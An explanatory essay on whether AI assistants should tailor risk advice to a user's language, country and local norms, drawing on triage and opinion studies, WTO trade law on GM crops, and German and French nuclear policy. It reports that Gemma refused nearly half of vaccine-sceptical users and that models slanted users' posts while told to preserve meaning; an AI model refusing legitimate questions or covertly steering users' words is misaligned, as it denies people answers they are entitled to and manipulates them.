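The experiment concerned American politics, and few of its findings about size would apply directly to hazards. But Americans' confidence in childhood vaccines now differs by party, so a parent who mentions being conservative might get a different answer about vaccine mandates, or even about vaccine safety. Factual answers may change less than political ones. Researchers have tested more directly whether answers change with language and location.

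A model's stated opinions also only partly predict what it does in other tasks. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that models polishing people's posts shifted the opinions in them, even when told to preserve the meaning. The correlation between a model's stated opinion on a topic and the slant it added was 0.41, so stated opinion accounts for only about 17% of the variation in slant. A model could pass a test of its views on GM food and still make a farmer's letter about GM crops more favourable than she intended.

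Developers have replaced most of the models in these studies, and there appears to be no audit of risk stances in the leading models of late 2026. *Think Again!* (2025) found that newer models had stronger and more consistent leanings than older ones, and Röttger and colleagues found that larger models tended to have clear stances on more issues than smaller ones from the same family. Both results suggest current models may have firmer defaults than the ones studied, but a developer can change a default by rewriting its guidelines.

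Researchers could fill the gap by asking about all three technologies, with separate questions for the risk estimate, the weighting and the threshold. With six wordings, four kinds of user and 15 repetitions, this would require only 3,240 answers from each model, compared with the 105,930 that *MILLSTONE* collected.

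## Does the advice change with the user's language or country?

Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash rated the same symptoms about equally severe in six languages, but it recommended the emergency room in 30% of its English answers and none of its Japanese ones (Wong, 2026, *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*). Although the experiment concerns a headache, it is the clearest test so far of whether a model's advice about the same risk changes with the user's language.

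### One patient in six languages

The imaginary patient is 38 and has had a two-week headache that painkillers do not relieve, with worsening blurred vision, morning nausea and occasional spots in the field of view. The cause could be a tension headache or dangerous pressure inside the skull. Wong chose an ambiguous case so that context could change the decision.

Wong wrote the description separately in each language, without machine translation, and submitted each version 30 times. The model had to score the severity from 1 to 10 and choose between the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care. Wong then repeated the test with a *location anchor*, an instruction to assume that the patient was in the United States.

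| Language of the prompt | Average severity score, no location | Emergency room advised, no location | Emergency room advised, US location |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.7 | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 8.0 | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 8.0 | 20% | 96.7% |
| Spanish | 7.8 | 13.3% | 70% |
| Hindi | 8.0 | 0% | 73.3% |
| Japanese | 8.0 | 0% | 46.7% |

The severity score, the closest measure here to a risk estimate, hardly changed, but the recommended action did. With only 30 runs per language, chance could explain why Chinese and Spanish differ from the others in the third column, but it is unlikely to explain the difference between 30% and zero.

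Wong also tried anchors in the other direction. When the English prompt placed the patient in Tokyo, the rate fell from 30% to 6.7%, or two runs out of 30. With Mumbai it fell to zero.

Finally, Wong checked whether the model had misunderstood the Japanese by having it translate the Japanese description into English and then assess the translation. The model recommended the emergency room 36.7% of the time, close to the rate for the original English, so the Japanese version had evidently conveyed the same symptoms.

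### Does the model infer a country?

Wong argues that the model infers where the patient lives from the language and then applies that country's medical habits. Patients in Japan normally go to a clinic first, while doctors in the United States often practise "defensive medicine", ordering extra care partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Some of the results fit this explanation well. English prompts that placed the patient in Tokyo or Mumbai produced almost the same rates as Japanese and Hindi prompts that gave no location.

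The results for prompts that placed the user in the US fit less well with the idea that language matters only as a clue to location. If that were true, stating the location should have made the six languages agree. Instead, emergency room referral rates ranged from 40% in English to 96.7% in Chinese, a spread of 57 percentage points, compared with 30 points when the prompt gave no location. For two patients with the same symptoms in the same American city, the model would send the one writing in Chinese to the emergency room more than twice as often as the one writing in English.

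Perhaps a Chinese prompt about a patient in the United States suggests a visitor or a recent immigrant with no regular doctor. Or the added sentence may draw more attention to American practice when nothing else in the prompt suggests it. Wong did not test either possibility. The Arabic result also fits the theory poorly, because it was 30%, the same as English, and Wong does not say which country's habits would produce that figure.

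The model's written reasoning doesn't show how the language affected its answer, since it described the same medical picture in every language and never mentioned geography. The translation check shows that the model understood the Japanese, but not whether the Japanese text made it answer as if the patient were in Japan or affected the answer in some other way.

Advice may differ between languages because models reason better in some than in others. In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026), two physicians scored answers to 180 clinical cases on both diagnosis and reasoning. The steady severity scores in Wong's experiment are evidence against this explanation, though a model can reach "8 out of 10" through either good or bad reasoning.

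So the model probably infers a country, but that cannot be all it does. Wong paired Tokyo only with English, so it would have been useful to also test a Japanese prompt that named Tokyo.

The experiment also covered just one model and one set of symptoms. Wong did not ask doctors in any of the countries what they would advise, so the results don't show which rate is correct. If these symptoms call for a same-day scan, the 30% rate in English was much too low as well.

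### Adapting to a place and stereotyping a language

An assistant adapts to a place when it knows where the user is and accounts for local facts, such as whether a clinic can arrange an urgent scan. If it guesses the user's location from their language and treats the guess as fact, it is stereotyping speakers of that language.

For a Japanese speaker in Tokyo, language and location lead to the same advice. They can lead to different advice for anyone who has moved, is travelling or prefers to write in a second language. A Hindi speaker in San Francisco who doesn't mention the city would get the model's advice for Hindi, which never included the emergency room in Wong's test. If she mentions the city, the advice includes the emergency room 73.3% of the time. Spanish and Arabic are each the main language of many countries, so guessing a user's country from either language will often be wrong,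 even for people who have never left home.

A test on public rules and services provides better evidence that models make such guesses. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in both English and Chinese. No prompt named a country. An annotator who could not see which model had written each answer recorded which country's rules the answer described.

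When the researchers told the models to give a single answer, 74.5% of the answers to English prompts described American rules and 53.3% of the answers to Chinese prompts described China's. Without that instruction, many answers compared several countries or kept to general principles, which is safer for a user whose location is unknown. The single-answer instruction made the models commit to one country much more often, while asking for a direct and concise answer had little effect.

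All seven models, wherever they were developed, were more likely to assume China when prompted in Chinese and the United States when prompted in English. Under the single-answer instruction, models developed in China described American rules in 81.1% of their answers to English prompts, compared with 69.6% for models developed in the United States.

Wang and Suresh do not claim to have isolated the effect of language. The Chinese and English phrases may differ slightly in meaning, and companies may add hidden instructions about location to the models they sell access to. The prompts also gave less detail than most real questions do. Even so, a parent in Copenhagen who asks in English which vaccines her child must have for school could receive a fluent account of American requirements, although vaccination in Denmark is voluntary.

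They recommend that an assistant ask where the user is, or begin by saying which country its answer covers. They acknowledge that frequent questions are tiresome and may be hardest on newcomers who do not yet know the local terms.

Models can also stereotype people who all write in the same language. For *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) took thousands of real conversations between people and chatbots and added the same new question to the end of each. A doctor had confirmed that the right answers to the medical questions did not depend on who was asking. Two models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, still changed their answers depending on the earlier conversation. They were particularly sensitive to the user's age, religion, region of birth and region of residence, which in some subject areas affected the answers to at least half of the questions.

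These effects are easy to overstate. For the medical and legal subjects, the researchers chose questions on which each model was uncertain, and such answers are the easiest to change. Some users may also have stated where they came from. But a user who has only chatted about her weekend would not expect the conversation to affect whether the assistant tells her to see a doctor.

### Does the local language bring local opinion with it?

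A model trained on Polish text sometimes reflects Polish opinion when a user writes in Polish. Notes from Poland (2025), a news site, reports a study in which Christina Walker and Joan Timoneda asked older ChatGPT models to complete sentences such as "A woman who has an abortion is". GPT-3.5 was 23% more likely to give a liberal completion in Swedish than in Polish, and English fell in between. Public opinion differs in the same direction, since 36% of Poles but only 4% of Swedes told Pew that abortion should be illegal. The models' answers on economics and health policy were also more conservative in Polish.

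Poland and Sweden are favourable cases because most people who write in Polish or Swedish live in one country. The match is much poorer across many countries. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini 13 survey questions in the languages interviewers had used in each country. The questions asked how far actions such as cheating on taxes, divorce and euthanasia can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

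The model's answers varied considerably by language, but not in the same way that public opinion varies by country. They were closest to public opinion in English-speaking and Western European countries. Differences between rich Western democracies and other countries were mostly smaller in the model's answers than in public opinion, while differences within each group were slightly larger.

The pattern also depended on the subject. The model condemned nearly all bribery, tax cheating and similar conduct in every language. Its answers on abortion, divorce and other personal matters clustered around those typical of Western countries, while its answers on political violence varied more between countries than people's answers do. A developer therefore couldn't correct the model with one adjustment for all subjects.

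The method can't distinguish between countries that share a language. Interviewers in Argentina, Chile, Mexico and Peru all used Spanish, so the researchers had to assign those countries the same model answers, regardless of how their publics differ. Any assistant that relies on language alone has the same limit.

Asking a model directly about a named society does not solve the problem. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models' estimates of what people in 90 societies consider appropriate behaviour with a survey of those societies. The models underestimated how much societies differ. In a follow-up that used the survey's own translations for 16 societies, every model still underestimated the differences.

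Prompting in the local language may make models less culturally sensitive for some countries. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of models' safety and cultural sensitivity, compared English and local-language prompts for seven countries and found almost identical average sensitivity, 47.54% in English and 47.48% in the local language. Models did slightly better in the local language for Spain, France and Germany, and slightly better in English for Turkey, South Korea, India and Japan. The paper suggests this is because much of the detailed commentary on non-European societies is in English. The evidence is weak, since the comparison covered only seven countries and the differences were at most about six points.

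### Taking the side of the language

The shifts become more worrying when two countries are in dispute. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 political issues. Seven of the issues were disputes between countries with different languages, and the researchers asked about these in both languages, using the models that could answer. In 36.7% of these cases, the model reversed its stance when the language changed. For example, when asked who was justified in the dispute over the Aegean islands, GPT-4o-mini favoured Greece in Greek and Turkey in Turkish.

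Their likely explanation is that Greek writing mostly supports the Greek claim and Turkish writing the Turkish one, so the language of the prompt determines which arguments the model draws on. The same could happen with a reactor near a border, if people on one side value its electricity and people on the other only fear an accident. People living a few kilometres apart would then get opposite accounts of the same plant, each confirming what most people around them already think.

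Switching languages changed the models' stances about as often as arguing with them did. Across the seven models tested in other languages, translation changed 30 stances, and a short argument for the opposing view changed 27. The comparison is rough because translation covered fewer issues, but when a dispute was tested in two languages, the researchers counted a change in either one.

In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, the stance stayed the same under every method the researchers tried. For example, no model changed its answer on whether the blockade of Qatar was justified. Answers about vaccine safety may well be harder to shift than answers about sovereignty, because questions about sovereignty have no equivalent of a cohort study.

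The language in which a model reasons can matter more than the language of the question. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had models advise a fictional country on whether to launch a nuclear weapon. Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted in English, launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Five of the nine models showed no language effect, and four of those launched almost every time. In Wong's experiment, the model had to write its reasoning in English regardless of the patient's language, so an assistant that reasons in the user's language might behave differently.

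### Caution about risk itself

The experiments so far concern advice, rules and opinions. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much people and models will give up to avoid uncertainty, which is closer to risk weighting. They used surveys in which people in Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing had chosen between lotteries. Two OpenAI models then played the part of each respondent and were given only the person's age, gender, education, income and city.

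The researchers summarised the choices with a number, r. They assumed that a prize of x is worth x^(1−r)/(1−r) to the person who wins it. If r is 0, the person cares only about the average payout, and a higher r means the person is more cautious.

| City | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
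| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

One of the Hong Kong lotteries gave an even chance of winning 50 or 2,000, for an average of 1,025. By this formula, someone with the average Hong Kong score would accept a guaranteed payment of about 470 instead of the lottery. The formula gives about 130 for GPT-4o's score.

The models were more cautious than people in every comparison but one of the eight, o1-mini in Hong Kong. The prompts included an instruction to compare the average payouts, which should have made the models less cautious if it had any effect.

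GPT-4o put the four cities in the right order, from Hong Kong, the most cautious, to Nanjing, the least. This is weaker evidence of cultural knowledge than it seems, because the surveys used different lotteries, the Dhaka respondents were all taxi drivers, and only 64 people took part in Sydney.

For Hong Kong and Nanjing, the researchers repeated the test with Chinese prompts. Both models matched the respondents less closely in Chinese than in English, although most of the original data had been collected in Chinese. Three of the four differences were small, but GPT-4o's score for Nanjing rose from 0.36 in English to 0.95 in Chinese, and the true figure was 0.13. The models were imitating people, and they might be less cautious when advising them. But the result doesn't support the idea that an assistant will pick up a user's attitude to risk from the user's language.

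### Knowing the person

Even if an assistant guesses the user's country correctly, it still lacks most of the information it needs to give safe advice. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected 15,555 real health conversations from paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the safety of ChatGPT's answers. Where a volunteer had revealed something relevant in earlier conversations, such as an illness or a medicine, Gemini rated the answer again with that information.

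The additional information raised the share of high-risk answers by 13 to 17 percentage points in each country. Among the same conversations, the gap between the countries with the highest and lowest shares was only 12 points before the judge had the information and 9 points afterwards. About one in four answers that had looked safe turned out to be unsafe for the person who asked, a proportion that was nearly the same in all four countries.

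Advice on fitness changed the most. It seemed to be one of the safest subjects until the judge knew about the user's health. Fasting or lifting heavy weights may be harmless for most adults but dangerous for someone with an ulcer or a recent operation.

The study rated the same ChatGPT answers with and without the extra information about the user, so it shows that the advice should have depended more on the person but doesn't show that it did. The judge was a model, and asking it whether an answer is safe for a user with a listed illness may make it more likely to report dangers. No clinician checked the ratings, though one of the researchers read 128 of the answers that had been rated high-risk without the extra information and found a specific fault in each. The volunteers were online workers, so the rates may not hold for other users.

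Some facts about a user should not change the assistant's answer. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) varied how sceptical of vaccine safety the user claimed to be and scored the answers from 0 (anti-vaccine) to 10 (the scientific consensus). Google's Gemma refused to answer strongly sceptical users 47% of the time and almost never refused anyone else. When it did answer them, its answers averaged about 8, compared with nearly 10 for other users. Yet sceptical users had the most to gain from a clear answer. Unlike an ulcer, which changes what advice is safe, a user's doubts do not affect whether a vaccine is safe.

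### When the format matters more than the country

All of these comparisons assume that a model has a fairly steady position, which language or location can then shift. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested that assumption with five leading models of the time and 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They changed only the presentation, such as by reversing the order of the answer options or asking for the words of an answer instead of its number. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

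The researchers also asked the models to answer as people from 15 countries would. On average, the models' answers were 6.1 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. A prompt that the researchers had optimised with examples cut this to 1.9 times. Even with that prompt, people's real answers from another country would, on average, have been a better guide to a country's views than the models' simulated answers.

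This is a serious problem for any study that uses a single wording, including Wong's. Wang and Suresh's result is more robust because they used 60 topics and found an effect in the same direction in all seven models under three sets of instructions.

The answers a model can choose from can matter as much as the wording. Earlier researchers had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues found a similar ranking when they forced the model to choose, but when they added a neutral option, the model chose it every time. Wong's model had to choose between the emergency room, a doctor and self-care, and had no option to ask where the patient was.

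## Should an assistant follow the norms of the user's country?

An assistant that asks where a patient lives must still decide how to use the answer. If doctors there usually send people with headaches to a clinic first, the assistant could recommend the clinic because that is the custom, or treat the custom as one fact among several. The case for following local norms is stronger than it may seem, and governments have applied a version of this policy in trade law for three decades.

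### The case for deference

People who live with a risk have some claim to decide whether to take it. Each patient can accept or refuse an operation, but individual consent does not work for a power station, because a single refusal would stop it for everyone. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson presumes that nobody may expose another person to danger, but argues that this presumption gives way if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger each other, but each also benefits from being able to drive.

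Countries differ in which risks they accept. Unlike its neighbours, Germany lets drivers choose their own speed on much of its motorway network, and unlike France, it has closed its nuclear reactors. Germans accept some dangers from each other and avoid others, an arrangement they reached through decades of elections, lawsuits and protests. An assistant that judges only the reactors, by a threshold no German chose, ignores the rest of that arrangement.

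Local practice can also reflect conditions that an outsider doesn't know about. Indian clinics give newborns the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis, while American clinics generally do not. Both policies fit the evidence, because tuberculosis is common in India and rare in the United States, where the vaccine would also make a standard skin test for the disease harder to interpret. Good advice about a headache likewise depends on how far away the nearest scanner is, and the case for building a nuclear reactor depends on what other power sources are available. Residents and their doctors often know such things without writing them down, so a model's training text may not include them.

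A developer also lacks the authority of a national regulator. A food regulator answers to ministers and courts and, in a democracy, ultimately to voters. A Kenyan who dislikes an American company's view of GM maize cannot vote to change it. A regulator's mistakes mostly affect one country, but a developer that sets one threshold for everyone repeats its mistakes wherever people use the model.

Some objections to a food have little to do with physical harm. In *European Communities*, a 2009 analysis of a trade dispute over GM crops, Howse and Horn observe that people increasingly treat food as a matter of living rightly, for society as well as for themselves. Concerns about health mix with ethical and religious ones. An assistant would not tell a Hindu user that, because beef is safe, she has no reason to avoid it. A community that objects to altering genes arguably deserves the same courtesy,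 even if its members often express the objection as a worry about health.

### Respect without relativism

None of these arguments requires relativism, the claim that no society's choice is better than another's. A person can think her neighbour is foolish to climb mountains and still think the decision is his. An assistant could likewise judge that a country gives up too much for a tiny reduction in risk and still accept that its citizens are entitled to make that choice.

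Relativism would weaken the case for deference. A relativist cannot consistently say that it is wrong to overrule another society's choice, because that is a moral claim about every society, including those whose own norms favour overruling others. The philosopher Bernard Williams criticised this inconsistency in *Morality* (1972). The relativist can say only that some cultures value deference, which gives a developer from a culture that does not value it no reason to defer.

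Respect and relativism also lead to different answers. Suppose a user in Athens asks whether Greeks are right to be so wary of GM food. A relativist assistant could only say that Greeks are right by Greek standards. A respectful one could tell her that approved GM foods are as safe to eat as conventional ones, and that a country may still have reasons to keep the crops out of its fields. If she disagrees with most Greeks, relativism implies that she is wrong by definition, but she can respect Greece's decision and still argue against it.

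### An answer from trade law

Trade negotiators have faced a similar problem, because a government that bans foreign food may be protecting its citizens or its farmers. Their answer was the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS), which covers food safety and plant and animal health. It has bound members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) since 1995. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization reprints the text in *Introducing the WTO SPS and TBT Agreements*.

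Under the agreement, each country sets its own *appropriate level of protection*, meaning how much safety it wants. Many governments call this their acceptable level of risk, and it closely matches an assistant's acceptable-risk threshold. A country may aim for more safety than international standards would provide. However, it cannot choose its own estimate of the risk, because it must base its measures on a risk assessment and may not maintain them without sufficient scientific evidence.

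Further rules limit this freedom. Risk assessments must account for local conditions, such as how common a disease is. Countries may not set arbitrarily different levels of protection for different situations if the result is discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. When evidence is insufficient, a country may act provisionally on what is available, but must look for better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time.

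An assistant could divide the work in the same way. It would give users in Lyon and Leipzig the same estimate of the danger from a given reactor, while accepting that France and Germany have set different thresholds. Estimates and thresholds are harder to separate when a government says the evidence isn't good enough for the level of safety it wants. The EU, then a WTO member under the name European Communities (EC), made this argument in the EC–Biotech dispute.

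### What the EC–Biotech ruling decided

In May 2003, the United States, Canada and Argentina complained about European restrictions on GM crops. A WTO panel (2006) published its ruling more than three years later.

| What the complainants challenged | What the panel found |
|---|---|
| An undeclared halt to all approvals of GM products | The halt lasted from June 1999 to August 2003 and caused undue delay |
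| Delays in approving 27 particular products | The delay was undue for 24 of them |
| Nine bans by individual member states | No ban was based on a proper risk assessment |

The EC denied that the general halt existed. But according to *EC – Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a one-page case summary, five member states, the European Commission, or both had blocked approvals without any formal decision. The panel classed the halt as a decision about procedure, so it did not have to ask whether the halt had a scientific basis. Sungjoon Cho suggests in the American Society of International Law's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report* that this let the panel avoid a burdensome task.

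The panel cared more about the reason for a delay than its length. It was not persuaded that regulators had unduly delayed an application for a GM potato, even though the application had been pending for more than seven years. Regulators could take the time they reasonably needed to check a product, but could not use caution as a reason to postpone every decision.

The national bans raised the question of whether wanting more safety can make evidence insufficient, which an assistant also faces. Countries including France, Germany, Italy and Greece had banned some products that the EC's own scientific committees had assessed favourably. The EC defended the bans by arguing that evidence can be sufficient for one legislature and insufficient for another that wants more safety. Oliva and Zarrilli (2007) explain in *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case*, a United Nations briefing, why the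 panel disagreed. In the panel's view, evidence is insufficient only if scientists cannot use it to do an adequate risk assessment, and here they had already done one. A country could still want more safety, but that did not make the evidence insufficient.

Critics thought this too rigid. Oliva and Zarrilli warn that once one WTO member has assessed a risk, every other member might lose the right to take provisional measures. In an earlier dispute over hormone-treated beef, the WTO's appeals body had accepted that responsible governments may act on a minority scientific view. But the EC–Biotech panel required any such view to form part of the risk assessment. Howse and Horn argue that the panel could have paid more attention to the apparent shortcomings of the European assessments. They also expected a later appeal in the beef dispute to reduce the influence of the panel's ruling.

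The panel declined to say whether GM products are safe, though many people had hoped it would. *From 800 pages to 1* (2006), a summary of the panel's interim report, lists other questions the panel did not examine, such as whether GM and conventional products are alike and whether the EC may require approval before sale. In its full report, the WTO's *European Communities* (2006), the panel also declined to rule on whether the precautionary principle is part of general international law. Under the usual form of this principle, governments should not delay action against a serious threat just because the science is uncertain.

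The panel did not criticise the level of safety the EC had chosen, either. *Peter Van den Bossche on Biotech* (2006) points out that the EC had to finish the delayed approval procedures but did not have to approve the products. The panel also accepted that a measure with aims other than health or environmental protection could be lawful without a scientific basis, if it complied with other trade agreements. A government with an ethical objection to GM crops would therefore do better to state that objection openly than to defend its policy as a safety measure.

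The comparison with trade law has limits. The panel had to decide whether governments had broken a treaty, and it could reach only a few verdicts. An assistant does not block imports, and it can describe a minority scientific view while explaining how weak its support is. The ruling also did little to change European politics. In December 2006, a large majority of EU governments voted to support Austria's right to ban two GM maize varieties that the EU had approved.

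### GM and gene-edited crops in the EU today

Since 2015, EU law has let governments stop farmers growing an approved GM crop for reasons such as land use, agricultural policy or economic effects. Governments can now state these objections openly instead of disputing the EU's safety assessment and claiming that the crop is dangerous.

In June 2026, the EU adopted separate rules for many gene-edited plants. Gene editing changes a plant's DNA at chosen points, often without adding genes from another species. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes the new regulation's two categories. Category 1 covers plants with limited changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Plants with more extensive changes are in category 2 and stay under the strict GM rules, including risk assessment, authorisation and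 full labelling.

Governments may ban farmers from growing category 2 plants. Sellers must label category 1 seed so that farmers can choose, and a public database will list the varieties. Organic farmers may not use either category. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to make a known insecticide cannot enter category 1, however small the change, so the line between the categories seems to depend partly on what kind of farming the EU wants.

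The regulation came into force on 16 July 2026, but most of it applies only from 17 July 2028, according to the UK Government (2026). The European Commission is still preparing the detailed rules for checking which plants qualify for category 1. If a shopper in Vienna asks now whether a gene-edited tomato counts as GM food, the assistant should say yes. If the tomato qualifies for category 1, that answer will change in 2028, although the tomato will be the same. An assistant that treated the legal category as a measure of danger would then wrongly tell her that the tomato had become safer.

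The rules can also differ within one country. English law permits a similar group of gene-edited crops, known in Britain as "precision-bred" plants. Nobody may currently grow or sell them in Northern Ireland, which follows many EU rules on goods. For these crops, "the British norm" could mean either position.

### Germany and France

Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023, while France gets roughly two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power and plans to build more reactors. People in both countries can read the same studies of Chernobyl and Fukushima.

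After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government consulted two commissions. The reactor safety commission found German plants better protected than Fukushima's against floods and power failures. The other commission, on the ethics of energy supply, recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade. Its members acknowledged that the accident had changed how people saw the risk more than the risk itself. They supported the same policy despite weighing a possible disaster differently. Some thought the consequences of an accident could be too great to weigh against any benefit, while others were willing to compare nuclear power with the alternatives and agreed that Germany had less dangerous ones.

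France and Germany faced different choices when oil prices soared in the 1970s. Germany still had plenty of coal, but France had little oil or gas of its own and a declining coal industry, and it built most of its reactors in response.

Germany's last three reactors generated about 30 terawatt-hours a year. At Our World in Data's death rates, producing the same electricity from coal would kill about 750 people a year, and from gas about 90. Wind and nuclear power would each kill about one. The number of deaths caused by closing the reactors therefore depends mainly on which plants would have shut down instead. A supporter of the closures can accept these figures and still give great weight to the chance of an evacuation like Fukushima's. An opponent might reply that Germany's open-cast coal mines have also displaced whole villages.

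An assistant told to follow German norms would also have to choose among them, and one that relied on the law alone would miss most of the disagreement. The law required the reactors to close, but in Radiant Energy Group's survey that year, more Germans supported nuclear energy than opposed it. *歐洲能源變局* (2026), a report by Taiwan's Central News Agency, describes a renewed dispute in which the far-right party Alternative for Germany proposed restarting reactors in March 2026. People who grew up with the anti-nuclear movement strongly oppose the idea. In November, Euronews' *Kernenergie als Lösung* (2026) reported that experts were calling for a change of course, with nuclear power as part of the solution.

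### Norms that rest on a mistake

The most obvious objection to following local norms is that they can rest on false beliefs. If parents in a district refuse the MMR vaccine because they think it causes autism, an assistant that follows the local norm will repeat the error to the next parent who asks.

Under the approach used in trade law, an assistant would defer to the user's country on how much risk is acceptable, but never on how large the risk is. This works when a government gives its reasons separately from its risk estimate, as the EU's 2015 rules encourage. It is harder with public opinion, because polls rarely show people's reasons.

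One useful test of a norm is whether people would still hold it if they knew the facts. People who object to the MMR vaccine only because they believe it causes autism would not, while people who object to companies owning seeds probably would. An assistant cannot run this test on a whole country, but it can do something similar with one user by giving her the risk estimate and then asking whether anything still worries her. This is harder when national health authorities disagree about the facts, which is a problem for any assistant that relies on experts.

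### Majorities, migrants and travellers

A user may disagree with the majority in her country, even when that majority is well informed. Opinion on GM food varies far more within regions than between them, so an assistant that guesses a user's values from her country will often be wrong.

Defenders of deference can reply that some decisions have to be collective, since Spain cannot have a separate nuclear policy for each Spaniard. That is a good reason to accept Spain's decision as binding, but not for an assistant to repeat the majority's opinion to every Spaniard. Self-determination depends on citizens being able to question current policy. An assistant that told each of them the policy was right would interfere with the debate that gives the policy its authority. For private choices, such as what to eat for dinner, the case for deferring to the majority is much weaker.

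Hansson's condition also requires more than a majority vote. The system has to be fair to each person it exposes to risk, and a majority can easily approve a plant whose risks fall mainly on a poor district that gets few of the benefits.

People who move between countries raise a further problem. In the triage experiment, the advice changed with the language of the prompt, even when the prompt placed every patient in the United States. Defenders of deference can answer that an assistant should base its advice on where the person will face the risk, regardless of their language or nationality. A family moving from Mumbai to Chicago before their baby is born needs advice that reflects how rare tuberculosis is in Chicago. The SPS agreement similarly requires measures to suit the area concerned, which may be part of a country or extend across a border.

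People take their values with them when they move. A Japanese engineer who moves to Texas may feel the same about radiation as she did in Osaka. An assistant can infer from her location which laws, diseases and clinics matter to her, but very little about how much risk she would accept.

### Governments that citizens cannot remove

The argument from self-determination assumes that a community made the choice. On 1 May 1986, five days after the explosion at Chernobyl, Soviet officials went ahead with the May Day parade in Kyiv, about 100 kilometres away. An assistant that followed official advice would have told families it was safe to attend.

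If a developer deferred only to governments that citizens can vote out, it would have to decide which governments qualify, and a foreign company would again be judging other countries' politics. The type of government is also an unreliable guide to how good its advice is. An unelected government may have an excellent vaccination schedule that reflects local disease rates, while officials in Japan, a democracy, gave out false information about safety at the Fukushima plant.

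It would be safer for an assistant to treat official rules everywhere as facts the user may need, but not as evidence of the danger. If a repressive government bans sharing radiation readings, the assistant should tell a user there about the ban, because she could go to prison for breaking it. It should also give her the best available estimate of the radiation, even if her government presses the AI company to withhold it.

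### Keeping a fear alive

Deference could also preserve a fear that people would otherwise lose. Germans seem to have warmed to nuclear power since 2011. If most Germans had spent those years asking an assistant that repeated the prevailing view, opinion might have changed more slowly, because each repetition would have made the fear seem better supported without adding any new evidence.

A single model that pushed every country towards one risk threshold would also be dangerous, because it would remove the protection that comes from countries setting different standards. Around 1960, West Germany, Britain and many other countries allowed the sale of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve it. If every regulator had applied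 West Germany's standard of proof, many more children would have been harmed.

This is a good argument for letting countries set different thresholds, but it does not justify leaving users with a false estimate of the risk. Kelsey refused to approve the drug because the manufacturer had not given her adequate evidence that it was safe, and she kept asking for more.

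## Should it follow the experts, and which ones?

If an assistant gives users in every country the same risk estimate, the natural source is the people who study the hazard. Following them is harder when they disagree, or when a government overrules its own experts and publishes the result under their name, as the United States did in November 2025.

### Why follow experts at all?

The main reason to follow the experts is accuracy. A parent who wonders whether the MMR vaccine causes autism cannot repeat the Danish study, because she would need the medical records of more than 650,000 children and the statistical skill to adjust for their family histories. If an assistant sets out both sides and leaves her to judge, she has no way of doing it well. If it tells her what researchers found and how certain they are, she can think about things she knows better than they do, such as how her child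 coped with the last injection.

Experts can also be badly wrong. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors, advised that children at high risk of allergies eat no peanuts until age three. It dropped the advice in 2008 for lack of evidence. In 2015 Du Toit and colleagues reported a trial in which 640 high-risk infants either ate peanut products regularly or avoided them. By age five, 17.2% of the avoidance group had a peanut allergy, compared with 3.2% of the group that ate them. An assistant that repeated the 2000 advice would have helped to cause allergies.

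This objection is weaker than it looks, because other experts found the mistake, and parents who ignored the advice had no better evidence. But the advice had always rested on very little evidence, and an assistant could have pointed that out. An assistant should report how good the evidence is as well as what the experts conclude.

### Choosing between experts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered what a novice should do when two experts disagree. The novice knows too little to judge the subject directly, but can look at five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, what credentials each has, whether either has a stake in the answer, and how often each has been right before.

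All five kinds of evidence have limits. A novice can't check the premises of a technical argument, though she may notice that one expert answers objections and the other ignores them. Goldman thought a track record might be her best evidence. She can't calculate the date of an eclipse, but she can see on the day whether the astronomer was right. For rare disasters, a track record takes far too long to build up. Suppose an engineer puts a reactor's yearly chance of a severe accident at 1 in a million, when the true figure is 1 in 10,000. There is still a 99.6% chance that the reactor will run for 40 years without an accident, and that his estimate will look right the whole time.

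Agreement among experts counts for less when they are not independent. Suppose an expert gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right, and the novice starts with no idea of the answer. The expert's opinion makes the odds 4 to 1 that his answer is correct. If two equally reliable experts independently reach the same answer, the odds rise to 64 to 1 (4 × 4 × 4), or about 98%. If they just repeat whatever the first expert says, the odds stay at 4 to 1. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe everything he believes, so even a thousand followers add no evidence that he is right.

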